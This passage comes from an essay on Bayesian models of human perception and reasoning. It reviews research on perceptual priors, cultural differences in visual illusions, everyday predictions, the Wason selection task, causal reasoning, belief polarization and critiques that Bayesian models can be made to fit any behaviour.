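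Pisu and colleagues also built their own efficient-coding model, with a prior for the relative sizes and weights of two objects. It accounted for almost 99% of the variation in the ratios people perceived. But it failed to predict how much their answers varied, which an efficient-coding model should explain as well as the biases. People's answers were most consistent when the two weights were similar, while in the model consistency depended mainly on the relative sizes. The model also failed to predict how the error would be divided between the two cubes. Bays's model predicted the average error for each cube reasonably well, but it could not explain why the other cube in the pair affected the answer, and it also got the variability wrong.

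Another explanation treats density as a cue instead of a prior. In *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion*, Wolf, Bergmann Tiest and Drewing (2018) propose that people average two estimates of heaviness, one from an object's mass and one from its density, weighting each by its reliability. This correctly implies that the illusion should weaken when people have poor information about size. The model explained 96% of the variation in the weights that Pisu and colleagues' participants reported, but it also leaves out the other cube. It is unclear why a good estimator would use density this way, since a dense object may be heavy or light depending on its size, and someone who knows both its size and density can work out its weight.

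The illusion can produce judgements that cannot all be true. *“Impossible” Somatosensation and the (Ir)rationality of Perception* reports that people holding objects in their hands can feel a single object as heavier than a group that includes it. Like the conjunction fallacy, this judgement ranks a part above the whole that contains it.

A non-Bayesian equation with seven adjustable numbers fitted Pisu and colleagues' data best. In this equation, a cube feels heavier if it is denser, and density matters about three times as much when the two cubes have similar weights as when their weights are very different. Pisu and colleagues say they do not know why density has this effect or why the effect is larger when the weights are similar.

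## Where do perceptual priors come from, and must they match the world?

Most of these models assume a prior without explaining its origin. The slow-speed model, for example, predicts the same illusions whether people are born expecting slow movement or learn to expect it. To find out where priors come from, researchers have tried to change them in adults and have studied people and animals with very different visual experience.

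### Moving the light

People see a disc that is bright at the top as a bump because they assume light comes from above. Experimenters can measure this assumption by rotating the disc and recording how often a person sees a bump at each angle. If she sees bumps most often when the bright edge is 10° left of the top, her prior for the light's direction is centred 10° left of overhead.

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, used touch to shift people's prior about where light comes from. People looked at shaded discs with one eye and could also feel their shapes. The shapes they felt fitted a light about 30° to one side of the direction each person had assumed, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like dents. When people later judged discs by sight alone, their assumed light direction had moved slightly towards the training direction.

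The training also changed how light or dark people judged the surfaces to be in a picture resembling a folded card, which had not been part of the training. This judgement, too, depends on where a person thinks the light is, because if both halves of the card send the same amount of light to the eye, the half that faces the light must be made of darker material. The result suggests that people had not simply learned new answers for particular discs.

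Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) compared kinds of training in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*. Eleven people who learned by touch shifted their prior on the first day. Another eleven touched the discs and could also see their depth with both eyes from the start of each training trial. They learned much less, despite having more information. Ten others, who did not touch the discs, saw the depth only occasionally, on the same schedule as the first group's touches, and learned about as much as the first group.

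Adams and colleagues concluded that people revise the prior most readily when new evidence overturns what they have just perceived. An ideal learner would not need to misperceive a disc first, because if she knew its shape from the start, she could work out from its shading where the light was. So the visual system can revise a prior in the right direction without using the best method.

The effects lasted for days, even though people had returned to ordinary surroundings, where light presumably came mostly from overhead. They may have kept a separate prior for the laboratory. In *Learning different light prior distributions for different contexts*, people learned to expect red light from roughly overhead and green light from 10° to one side. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior* found that training shifted the light prior when people judged shapes, but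 not when they searched for one shaded object among others.

None of this shows whether people are born with the prior or learn it, because they could revise an innate prior too. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* notes that some theorists considered the prior innate, while a 2011 study by Stone found that it requires experience during development. Visible cues to the lighting may matter more than the prior, in which case an inaccurate prior would be less of a problem in everyday scenes.

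### Expecting faster motion

People's expectations about speed can also change. In *Changing expectations about speed alters perceived motion direction* (2011), Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès showed 12 people a field of slanted lines that drifted to the right. The lines moved either slightly upwards, at right angles to their own length, or slightly downwards, at an oblique angle to it, and the participants had to say which.

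When the lines are faint, their ends are hard to see, and several movements look alike. For example, an oblique movement at 4 degrees per second is easy to confuse with a movement at right angles to the lines at about 3.1 degrees per second. A slow-speed prior favours the slower movement, and people's perception was at first biased towards movement at right angles.

Six people then practised with lines moving at 8 degrees per second and six with lines moving at 4, in daily sessions on five days. Everyone was tested with lines moving at 4. In the fast group, the bias towards reporting movement at right angles to the lines shrank from day to day and then reversed, so that they reported oblique movement too often. The slow group's bias hardly changed. During practice, the fast group still tended to report movement at right angles, so they hadn't just got used to pressing one key.

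Sotiropoulos and colleagues reproduced the results with a Bayesian model in which the centre of the fast group's prior moved from 0 to 6.2 degrees per second. That figure comes from fitting a model with ten adjustable parameters to the same judgements, so it is not an independent measurement of what people expected. In the model, the prior could move only horizontally, and all the patterns drifted to the right, so people might have learned to expect fast movement to the right rather than fast movement in general.

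Chalk, Seitz and Seriès (2010) found that people also quickly came to expect the directions of motion they saw most often. They then perceived other directions as closer to those than they really were, and sometimes saw motion when there was none.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

If a few hours of training can change a prior, a lifetime in one kind of environment might change it much more. For decades, the main evidence for this came from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the fins at its ends splay outwards than if they fold back along the line, like an arrowhead.

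One explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that people who grow up among buildings learn to see the fins as corners. Splayed fins resemble the far corner of a room, and folded ones resemble the near corner of a house. If two lines produce images of equal length, the one further away must be longer, so the line with splayed fins looks longer. In Bayesian terms, the illusion would come from a high prior for right-angled corners, and people who rarely see such corners should not experience the illusion.

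In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures and found that the Müller-Lyer illusion was strong among Americans in Illinois and almost absent among San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. Their study became a standard example of how culture shapes even basic perception.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), argue that this conclusion is almost certainly wrong. Some of their evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the lines were equal in length, the fish preferred the one with splayed fins at its ends. They had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants, and had never seen a corner from the outside.

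Other evidence comes from children in India who had been blind with cataracts, apparently from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye of each child. The bandages came off two days later, and researchers tested nine of the children soon afterward. All nine chose the line with splayed fins as the longer one in every version of the test. When tracing raised lines with a finger, people who have always been blind also experience the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people do.

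The original data have problems as well. Segall's team excluded many participants, sometimes more than half of a group. Those excluded included people who always gave the answer that the illusion predicts, which could have removed the people most susceptible to it. The team acknowledged that with everyone included, their Zulu participants would have looked more like the Western ones. Other studies found the opposite pattern. In 1905 W. H. R. Rivers reported a stronger illusion among forest-dwelling people in India than among the English, and a later study found that rural Xhosa people in South Africa were more susceptible than urban ones.

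Amir and Firestone make a strong case that people don't need to grow up among buildings to have the illusion. Experience might still affect its strength, which the test with the nine children was too simple to measure. Even if the illusion is inborn, that doesn't show that people are born with a prior about corners. It also occurs with curved fins, and even with groups of dots and no lines. The visual system might instead average the length of the whole figure or misplace the ends of the line, and neither explanation requires a prior.

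People from different cultures do seem to see some other patterns differently. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* tested the Coffer illusion, an image that can be seen as rectangles or circles. It found that 97% of participants from Britain and the United States saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* reports large differences between urban and rural participants in several more illusions, and presents them as a reply to Amir and Firestone.

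These differences are too large to dismiss, but they could have several causes. Villagers may have a lower prior for rectangles, or they may pay attention to different parts of the image. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when larger shapes surround it. De Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues reported in *More accurate size contrast judgments in the Ebbinghaus illusion* that Himba participants experienced this less strongly than English ones. They attributed the difference to attention, specifically a habit of focusing on local details.

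It also matters whether people can learn to see what they at first miss. Amir and Pitt (2026), in *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?*, distinguish cultures that favour one mental process but leave the alternatives intact from cultures in which people permanently lose the alternatives they don't use. Someone who sees circles first and rectangles a minute later can still see both. A strong prior could make the circles appear first, and more time or a hint could overcome it.

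### Coherent but inaccurate

A prior can meet one standard and fail another. It can be coherent without matching how often things happen in the observer's environment.

Take the observer from the example of faint motion. With a noise variance of 9 and a prior variance of 16, she multiplies each signal by 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64. Her average squared error has two parts, one from the noise that remains and one from shrinking the true velocity:

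0.64² × 9 + 0.36² × (mean square of the true velocities)

If her prior is accurate, the mean square is 16 and her error is 3.7 + 2.1, or about 5.8. In a faster environment, where the mean square is 100, her error is 3.7 + 13.0, or about 16.6. Taking every signal at face value would give an error of 9 in both environments, so her prior reduces her error in the first and increases it in the second.

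She is equally coherent in both environments. Her credences obey the axioms, she conditionalizes on each signal, and she picks the estimate she expects to have the lowest loss. Before she learns anything about the new environment, she expects an error of 5.8 there too. Showing that someone's perception is Bayesian is therefore not enough to show that it is accurate. Researchers also have to compare the person's prior with the world.

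### Comparing priors with the world

To test whether a prior matches the environment, researchers need to measure each separately. Ahna Girshick, Michael Landy and Eero Simoncelli did this for the tilt of lines in 2011. They inferred people's priors from their judgements of tilt, much as Stocker and Simoncelli had done for speed, and then measured how often each tilt occurred in photographs. The priors matched these frequencies well, and both peaked at vertical and horizontal.

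Neural recordings offer another possible check on a prior. If the brain codes efficiently, it should represent common values most precisely, so the precision of its neurons at each speed should show which speeds it treats as common. In 2022 Ling-Qi Zhang and Stocker compared a slow-speed prior inferred from human judgements with the precision of neurons in a motion area of the monkey brain, and found that the two agreed closely. This is good evidence that the prior is more than a convenient way to summarize people's errors. But the comparison is between humans and monkeys, and it assumes efficient coding. It also doesn't show whether slow speeds are as common in the world as the prior implies.

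Scene measurements can also suggest where an illusion comes from. As Amir and Firestone describe, Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in a set of natural scenes with few or no human artefacts. They searched the images for places that matched the Müller-Lyer figure and calculated how long the physical sources of those lines were. Lines with splayed fins tended to come from longer objects. The bias was equally strong in scenes that included buildings. A prior that matched natural scenes, whether learned or evolved, could therefore produce the illusion anywhere.

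Priors match the world much less closely for size and weight than for tilt, since the prior that Bays fitted to the size–weight illusion was far broader than the range of real objects. So the close match for tilt is no reason to assume that other priors match the world closely too.

### Should a prior match the world?

In 2013, the psychologist Jacob Feldman argued against the assumption, held by many researchers, that perception is best when the prior equals the true frequencies in the environment. In a later paper, *What Are the "True" Statistics of the Environment?*, he points out that traditional Bayesians regard a probability as a degree of belief, not an objective feature of the world. On that view, there is no "true" prior for an observer to match.

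The calculation above still holds despite this objection, because it uses only the frequencies of different speeds, whether or not anyone calls them the true prior. Someone who thinks credences are degrees of belief can still accept that some lead to smaller errors than others. It is harder to say which frequencies should count. Objects in a forest, cars on a motorway and patterns in a laboratory move at different speeds, and following an object with the eyes changes how fast its image moves across the retina. People who learn separate priors for red and green light seem to avoid relying on a single set of frequencies.

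Feldman's other argument is practical. An observer has seen only a limited sample of her environment, so a prior that matches the sample exactly will also reproduce the sample's chance features, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Suppose a child has met ten dogs and none has growled. If her prior for a growling dog equals that frequency, it is 0, and no later evidence could change it. Feldman concludes that when the environment is uncertain, as it nearly always is, a prior should be simpler and more spread out than the observed frequencies.

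The example of the two environments shows why this can help. In the fast one, an accurate prior has a variance of 100, so the observer should multiply each signal by 100/109, or about 0.92. The errors are:

| Prior | Error in the slow environment | Error in the fast environment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (multiply by 0.64) | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Broad (multiply by 0.92) | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| None (multiply by 1) | 9 | 9 |

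A prior that is too broad raises the error in the slow environment by about 2, while one that is too narrow raises it in the fast environment by about 8. An observer who considers the two environments equally likely does best to multiply by about 0.87, which gives an average error of 7.8. If she knew which environment she was in, a different multiplier would be better in either case.

Feldman is right that copying past frequencies is a poor rule for an observer with little experience. The case for matching priors to those frequencies gets stronger with experience, and evolution may have drawn on a very large sample of slow movements and vertical lines. Broad priors for unfamiliar objects might also explain part of the mismatch that Bays found, though Feldman's argument doesn't predict how large the mismatch should be.

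### Unexplained explainers

Researchers can change some priors and compare others with the world, but they still cannot say in detail how people come to have them. The philosophers Nico Orlandi, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin regard this as a serious fault in Bayesian models. They argue that a model that attributes an illusion to a prior explains very little unless it also accounts for the prior.

One partial answer is that priors come from other inferences. A commentary on the paper *The Predictive Processing Paradigm Has Roots in Kant* describes the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that the brain arranges its priors in a hierarchy and keeps adjusting them as sensory data arrive. An observer might treat the usual direction of the light as unknown and estimate it from all the discs she has seen and touched. Changing her prior would then be ordinary conditionalization at a higher level.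 But she would need a prior about usual light directions before she started, so the hierarchy doesn't fully explain where priors come from.

Rescorla accepts that the origin of priors is a large gap in the theory, and that a full account would probably involve both evolution and development. But he replies that an incomplete theory can still explain a great deal. Newton's physics uses objects' masses to explain how they move, without explaining how they came to have those masses. Darwin explained adaptation by natural selection without knowing how organisms pass on their traits, and biologists could see that the explanation was good before genetics existed.

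This seems right but incomplete. Darwin had plenty of evidence that offspring inherit traits, such as the results of animal breeding, even though he didn't know the mechanism. A prior needs similar evidence from outside the illusion it explains. The light-from-above prior has some, since training people on bumps and dents also changed how they judged the folded card. The prior in Bays's model of the size–weight illusion has much less, because Bays inferred it from the illusion and it fits real objects poorly.

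## Is everyday reasoning Bayesian when no probabilities are mentioned?

Researchers can test a prior more fairly if they can measure it without using the judgements it is meant to explain. Public records are enough for many everyday quantities, such as lifespans, which actuaries track, and film earnings, which websites list. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2006) used such records to work out the best guesses about these and other familiar quantities, and compared them with the guesses people made in response to questions that never mentioned probability.

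### Guessing a total from a part

The participants were 350 undergraduates. In one question, they predicted the final total for a film that had taken 10 million dollars so far. In others, they predicted how long a man would live, given his present age, or how long a cake needed to bake, given how long it had already been in the oven. Each student saw only one of five starting values for a given question.

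To apply Bayes' theorem, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that a chance meeting with a man is equally likely at any age he reaches. The likelihood of meeting him at a particular age is then 1 divided by his total lifespan. The prior comes from the records, and the best guess of his lifespan is the median of the posterior.

The right guess depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Film takings roughly follow what statisticians call a power law, in which most films earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones. If a film has taken t so far, the probability that its total will exceed x is about:

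(t / x)^1.7

This falls to a half when x is 1.5 times t. A film that has taken 40 million dollars should therefore finish with about 60 million, and one that has taken 6 million with about 9 million. The same rule would not work for lifespans, since it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112. Lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. With that prior, the best guess is close to 75 for the girl and about 85 for her grandfather. The reigns of Egyptian pharaohs follow a third kind of distribution, for which the best guess is that a pharaoh will rule for about 6.5 more years, however long he has already ruled.

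The students' median guesses followed all three patterns. They were indistinguishable from the Bayesian answers for lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of US House members. They were also close for cake baking times, which have an irregular distribution. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did not adjust the model to fit these guesses.

Students' guesses about pharaohs' total reigns were too high. When the researchers asked other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, nearly twice the true figure. Someone who believed this should predict a total reign of about 23 years for a pharaoh who has ruled for 11, compared with 17.5 years based on the records. A prior based on the 30-year answer fitted the guesses well, so the students seem to have reasoned well from a mistaken belief. Another question, about time spent on hold, was not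 a real test because nobody knew the true distribution and the researchers inferred a prior from the guesses themselves.

These results look very different from those of the cab problem, in which most people neglected the base rate. The students had learned about lifespans and films from experience, whereas people given the cab problem read the base rate in a sentence. Critics such as Marcus and Davis (2013) also suspect that Bayesian modellers tend to report the tasks that suit their models.

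### A person or a crowd?

Each median combined the guesses of roughly 25 to 40 students, so it could be accurate even if none of them knew much about the distribution. In 2008, Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed how this could happen. In their model, each person remembers only a few cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died. When asked to predict how long a 50-year-old man will live, the person ignores any relative who died before 50 and gives the lowest remaining age. If no case remains, the person adds a fixed percentage to the man's present age.

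A woman who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will answer 70, while a man who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 can only guess. Neither knows much about lifespans, but their memories are random draws from the real distribution, so the memories of a large group reflect it well. With only two memories per person, this model matched the students' median answers even more closely than the Bayesian model did.

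*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) describes a way to tell the two models apart. The researchers asked 35 people to make 20 predictions about each of eight quantities. After the first prediction for each quantity, the computer picked each new starting value at random between zero and the person's previous answer. Someone who said that a man would live to 80 might next have to predict the lifespan of a 33-year-old.

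The woman who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will answer 70 once the computer picks an age below 70, which it eventually will. All the later ages will then be below 70 too, so she will keep answering 70. In simulations of the two-memory model for lifespans, the answers always became fixed in this way within ten rounds. A Bayesian who draws each answer at random from her posterior will keep giving different answers, and in the long run their frequencies will match her prior, whatever value the computer started with.

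The first starting value had no detectable effect on people's answers after at most four rounds. The researchers pooled the answers from the last ten rounds for the six quantities they could check against records. The Bayesian model fitted better for four of them, and its average error was a little over a third of the two-memory model's. The two-memory model did slightly better for the other two, lifespans and poems.

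This is good evidence that people do not rely on the same two cases every time. They might still recall two new cases for each question, much as in the sampling models of probability judgement. Lewandowsky and colleagues considered this possibility but objected that it brings back the averaging over many samples that Mozer's group wanted to avoid. A person who can keep recalling new cases also has a large store of them, and so knows much more about the distribution than Mozer's group supposed.

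### Four cards

People also have to decide which evidence to look for. The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of this in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. Which ones must you turn over to find out if this rule is true: "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"?

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the logical answer is A and 7. In one set of early results, 4% of people chose those two cards, 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose only A. Philosophers and psychologists have often cited the task as evidence that people are irrational.

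Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that the popular choice is sensible for someone who treats the cards as a sample and wants to learn whether a general rule holds. They compared the task to testing whether eating tripe makes people sick. You could question someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well.

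Suppose that 10% of people have eaten tripe, and that 10% of those who haven't feel sick anyway. You think two hypotheses are equally likely: that tripe makes everyone who eats it sick, and that it has no effect. The probability that a sick person has eaten tripe is about 53% under the first hypothesis and 10% under the second. For a healthy person, the probabilities are 0% and 10%. If you question a healthy person and she has eaten tripe, the first hypothesis is false, but she will probably say she hasn't eaten any, which gives you very little information.

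Oaksford and Chater measured the value of each question by how many bits of uncertainty it should remove on average. One bit is the difference between an even chance and certainty. The table shows the results of their method for the tripe example and for a version in which both probabilities are 50%. The last column shows how often people chose each type of card in 34 experiments with 845 participants.

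| Person to question | Equivalent card | Expected gain at 10% (bits) | Expected gain at 50% (bits) | People choosing the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| Has not eaten tripe | K | 0 | 0 | 16% |

When tripe eating and sickness are rare, ranking the cards by expected information gain gives the same order as ranking them by how often people choose them. When they are common, the 7 card becomes as useful as the A card. Oaksford and Chater must therefore assume that people treat the properties mentioned in a rule as rare. Even then, their original theory predicted only the order of the cards. The expected information gain from the 2 card is about a fifth of that from the A card, but people chose the 2 card about two-thirds as often.

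A more basic difficulty is that Wason's instructions are usually about the four cards on the table, not a larger population. If the rule covers only those cards, the 2 card is useless, because no letter on its back could break the rule. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis of the task agrees with logic, and Jonathan Evans and David Over objected to Oaksford and Chater's measure of information. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater defended their assumptions and proposed an equivalent measure to meet Evans and Over's objection. The logical analysis still seems a better account of what participants are told to do. Oaksford and Chater's account is more plausible as a description of a habit people bring from everyday life, where most rules cover far more than four cases.

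### Making the cards less rare

If people choose cards for the information they offer, they should choose the 7 card more often when the property in the "if" part of the rule is more common. Kris Kirby found in 1994 that they did, but also that they chose the equivalent of the A card less often and the equivalent of the K card more often. The original model did not predict these last two changes. In *Optimal data selection*, Oaksford and Chater later revised the model to allow for exceptions to the rule, and reported that the new version could also account for them.

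Rules containing "not" provide an indirect test. Given the rule "If there is an A, there is not a 2", people tend to choose the 2 card, which is now a logically correct choice. Oaksford and Chater's explanation is that the second half of the rule describes something common, since most numbers are not 2. Evans proposed a simpler explanation, that people just pick the cards the rule names. Oaksford and Chater fitted their model to six experiments with such rules, along with a rival model that assumed people are slightly less likely to choose cards the rule does not name. The two models did about equally well, and statistical tests rejected both.

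More direct tests have also produced conflicting results. In 1999 Klaus Oberauer, Oliver Wilhelm and Ricardo Rosas Diaz varied the frequencies and did not find the effects that the theory predicts. In 2003 Oaksford and Wakefield did find them when they showed people many cards one at a time, so that people could experience the frequencies for themselves. The assumption of rarity has better support. Craig McKenzie and colleagues reported in 2001 that people tend to phrase "if … then" hypotheses in terms of rare events. So people may have a strategy that suits rare properties but adjust it only when the frequencies are obvious.

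### A new model for every story

Most everyday questions involve more than a single rule or distribution. The winner of a canoe race might depend on the crews' strength and effort, an injury or an old oar, but a Bayesian model can normally reason only about the factors its author included. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested a system that builds a new model for each story. A language model reads the story, lists the factors that seem relevant, works out how they affect one another and writes all this as a computer program. A separate procedure then uses the program to do the Bayesian inference. The proposal, like the simulation theory of intuitive physics, is that people reason with small mental models made for the occasion.

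The stories described tournaments in tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. People judged how strong each athlete was, how hard they had tried in a given match (or, for biathlon, how accurately they had shot) and who would win the next one. In the first experiment, with 78 people, the story explained how these factors combined to produce a result. The 80 people in the second had to work most of this out for themselves. The third added comments invented by other participants, for example that an athlete had pulled a shoulder muscle or just had an energy drink.

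In all three experiments, the system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. The same language model usually matched people less well when it answered the questions itself, even if it wrote out its reasoning first. The gap was largest in the third experiment, perhaps partly because the language model overreacted to surprises. When a slow runner beat a fast one once, the model sometimes reversed its judgments of the two, while people revised theirs more moderately.

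People's answers varied a lot, so matching them as well as they match one another was not very demanding. The third experiment had only 20 judges and nine stories. People's answers also clustered around particular values more than the system's did, a difference that the averages don't show. The researchers gave the system examples of programs for the other sports, and it could not handle an injury that affected only later matches until they showed it how to represent the order of events. They used a language model from 2024, and newer ones might match people better by themselves or write better programs.

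### Flat batteries and empty tanks

Simple causal problems make it easier to see how far people depart from Bayes' rule. Suppose a car fails to start if and only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each fault independently has a probability of 0.1. If the car doesn't start, the probability of a flat battery rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If you then find that the tank is empty, that probability should drop back to 0.1 because the empty tank fully explains the failure, a pattern known as explaining away.

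A related pattern concerns chains of causes, such as a power cut that lets a fridge get warm, which spoils the milk. Once you know how warm the fridge got and for how long, you can judge whether the milk has spoiled without knowing whether a power cut was to blame. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, list both patterns among the facts about human belief that are hard to explain if people only learn which things go together.

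People's judgements tend to move in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Benjamin Rottman and Reid Hastie reviewed the experiments in 2014 and found that explaining away was often too weak or missing. For example, someone whose car won't start might lower her credence in a flat battery only from 0.53 to 0.4 when she learns that the tank is empty. Rottman and Hastie also found that people kept taking the more distant cause into account when it should have become irrelevant.

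Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder proposed in 2020 that such errors come from sampling. In their model, people imagine a series of possible situations, starting with one in which all the causes and effects are present or all are absent, and changing one detail at a time. If they stop early, they spend too much time on situations in which the battery is flat and the tank is empty, so finding an empty tank doesn't lower their confidence that the battery is flat as much as it should.

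Causal knowledge can also help with problems that do state probabilities. In a 2007 experiment cited by Ambuehl and colleagues, Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum gave people a problem about breast cancer screening much like John's blood test. People neglected the base rate less often if the problem explained that harmless cysts cause false positives. In 2018 Brett Hayes and colleagues found that such explanations improved people's answers but rarely made them Bayesian.

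### Beliefs that matter to people

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied how people reason about capital punishment, which they care about more than whether a stranger's battery is flat. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against it. Every student read about two invented studies, one that found that the death penalty deterred murder and one that found that it didn't. Both sides thought the study they agreed with was more convincing, and both said the evidence had strengthened their original view.

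Bayes' theorem requires the first of these reactions. Suppose a supporter starts with credence 0.8 that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks each study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time. After reading both, she should have credence 0.55 that the study she agrees with is sound, and only 0.26 that the other is.

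Her credence in deterrence should still be 0.8, however, because the two studies cancel out. If she reweighed the same evidence using her new opinions of the studies, her credence would rise to about 0.87, but she would be counting her original belief twice. Lord and his colleagues criticized their students on similar grounds. They thought it reasonable to be suspicious of a surprising result, but not to treat evidence judged in this way as further support for the belief that prompted the suspicion.

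The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2019) that people do not revise all their beliefs in a Bayesian way. In his view, a "psychological immune system" protects the beliefs that people identify with from threatening evidence. An experiment published by Daniel Batson in 1975 seems to support this. Fifty girls at a church youth programme read a fake news report about evidence that Christianity rested on a fraud. The believers who accepted the report as true became more convinced that Jesus was divine. Their response is hard to justify, but they were only some of an already small group.

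Larger studies suggest that such reversals are rare. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more confident that it had them. This became known as the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and concluded in 2019 that backfire was very hard to find. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no sign of it in three survey experiments published in 2020, one of them about capital punishment.

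The 1979 result has a weakness too, since it relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993, students again said their views had become more extreme, but a comparison of their attitudes before and after did not confirm this.

So people usually change their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, even on subjects they care about. The changes are often small, but a Bayesian with a strong prior would also change little. To find out if people protect their beliefs, researchers have to separate what a person wants to be true from what she already thinks is true. Ben Tappin, Leslie van der Leer and Ryan McKay did this with 900 Americans before the 2016 presidential election. They asked participants which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win, then showed them evidence about the likely result.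 Participants changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected.

This is a better argument against a Bayesian account than polarization is, because in Bayesian decision theory wanting an outcome is no reason to think it more likely. A defender could reply that a candidate's supporters often distrust sources that predict defeat, and that this distrust is part of their prior. That may be true of some supporters, but to show it, the experiment would need to have measured their trust in those sources beforehand.

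Differences in trust can even make two Bayesians change their beliefs in opposite directions given the same evidence, as Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). This cannot happen if the two people consider only a hypothesis and some evidence and agree on the likelihoods, because the evidence then multiplies their odds by the same number. It can happen if the meaning of the evidence depends on something else they disagree about.

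Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister took bribes. Two readers agree that an honest paper would get such a story right 80% of the time and that a dishonest one would get it wrong 80% of the time. The first reader thinks the minister is 70% likely to be guilty and the paper 90% likely to be honest. The second reader puts these probabilities at 30% and 20%. After reading the story, the first reader should raise the probability of guilt to 87%, and the second should lower it to 17%. The second reader is like a conspiracy theorist who becomes more suspicious each time an official denies the plot.

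Jern and his colleagues also ran an experiment in which people with different background beliefs tended to change their minds in the directions that this kind of analysis predicts. Polarization alone therefore doesn't prove that people are irrational. But to predict that the readers will move apart, the newspaper example has to specify in advance how much each reader trusts the paper. A researcher who instead estimated their trust from how their opinions had changed could make a Bayesian model fit almost any change.

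## Can a Bayesian model be made to fit any behaviour?

John's positive blood test should leave him about 33% confident that he is ill. If he says 95%, a psychologist determined to call him Bayesian could assume that his prior was 0.5 instead of 0.025, which makes 95% the right answer. Or she could keep the prior at 0.025 and assume that he thinks only about 0.13% of healthy people test positive, instead of 5%. If he then refuses treatment, she could explain this by assuming that he would lose about 2 units from the untreated disease, not 10.

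*Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that she could always do this. Unless something constrains the prior, the likelihood and the utilities, all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality. So John's answer alone can't count for or against the theory, but several answers together can. If he said before the test that his risk was 2.5%, his prior wasn't 0.5. If he also knows that 5% of healthy people test positive, the second explanation fails too. Whether a Bayesian model could fit anything depends on what the researcher fixes before seeing the answers. From 2011 to 2015, psychologists and philosophers argued about how much Bayesian modellers fix in advance.

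### A model of reading

The psychologists Bowers and Davis, in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), warn that a successful Bayesian model may be only a "just-so story" built around data already known. One of their examples is the Bayesian reader, Dennis Norris's model of how people recognize printed words. Norris co-wrote the main reply to their criticism, so both sides have argued about this model.

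In the Bayesian reader model, each word's prior is its frequency in the language, and a person gathers noisy evidence about the letters until one word is probable enough. Suppose she stops at 95%, and each moment of looking multiplies the odds on the correct word by 10. A word that makes up one in 1,000 of the words she reads takes about 4.3 moments to recognise, one in 10,000 takes 5.3, and one in 100,000 takes 6.3, so each tenfold drop in frequency adds one moment.

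People's reading does show roughly this logarithmic pattern. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues point out in their reply, *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, that rival models, which simulate networks of simple connected units, include a logarithm only because it fits the data. In the Bayesian reader, the logarithm follows from the prior without any adjustment, which is a real advantage.

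Other parts of the model are much less constrained. People recognize words they learned early in life faster than equally common words they learned later, and Norris suggested that the prior could reflect this too. Glimpsing a word too briefly to notice it makes the word easier to recognize a moment later, which the model explains as a temporary rise in the word's prior. The original model could not explain why a glimpse of "talbe" helps people recognize "table", so Norris and Sachiko Kinoshita borrowed another model's way of representing letters, and a later paper favoured yet another way.

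Revising a model that fails is reasonable but, as Bowers and Davis note, the claim that reading is close to optimal stayed the same through all these revisions. If modellers respond to each failure by changing the prior or the likelihood, a good final fit is weak evidence for optimality.

The slow-speed model of motion has a similar history. Adding a function relating real to perceived contrast improved its fit, and others proposed a different prior or a second mechanism to explain the finding that faint patterns can look faster. Using one prior for everything is also a choice, since an ideal observer would presumably expect an oncoming car to move faster than a leaf in the wind.

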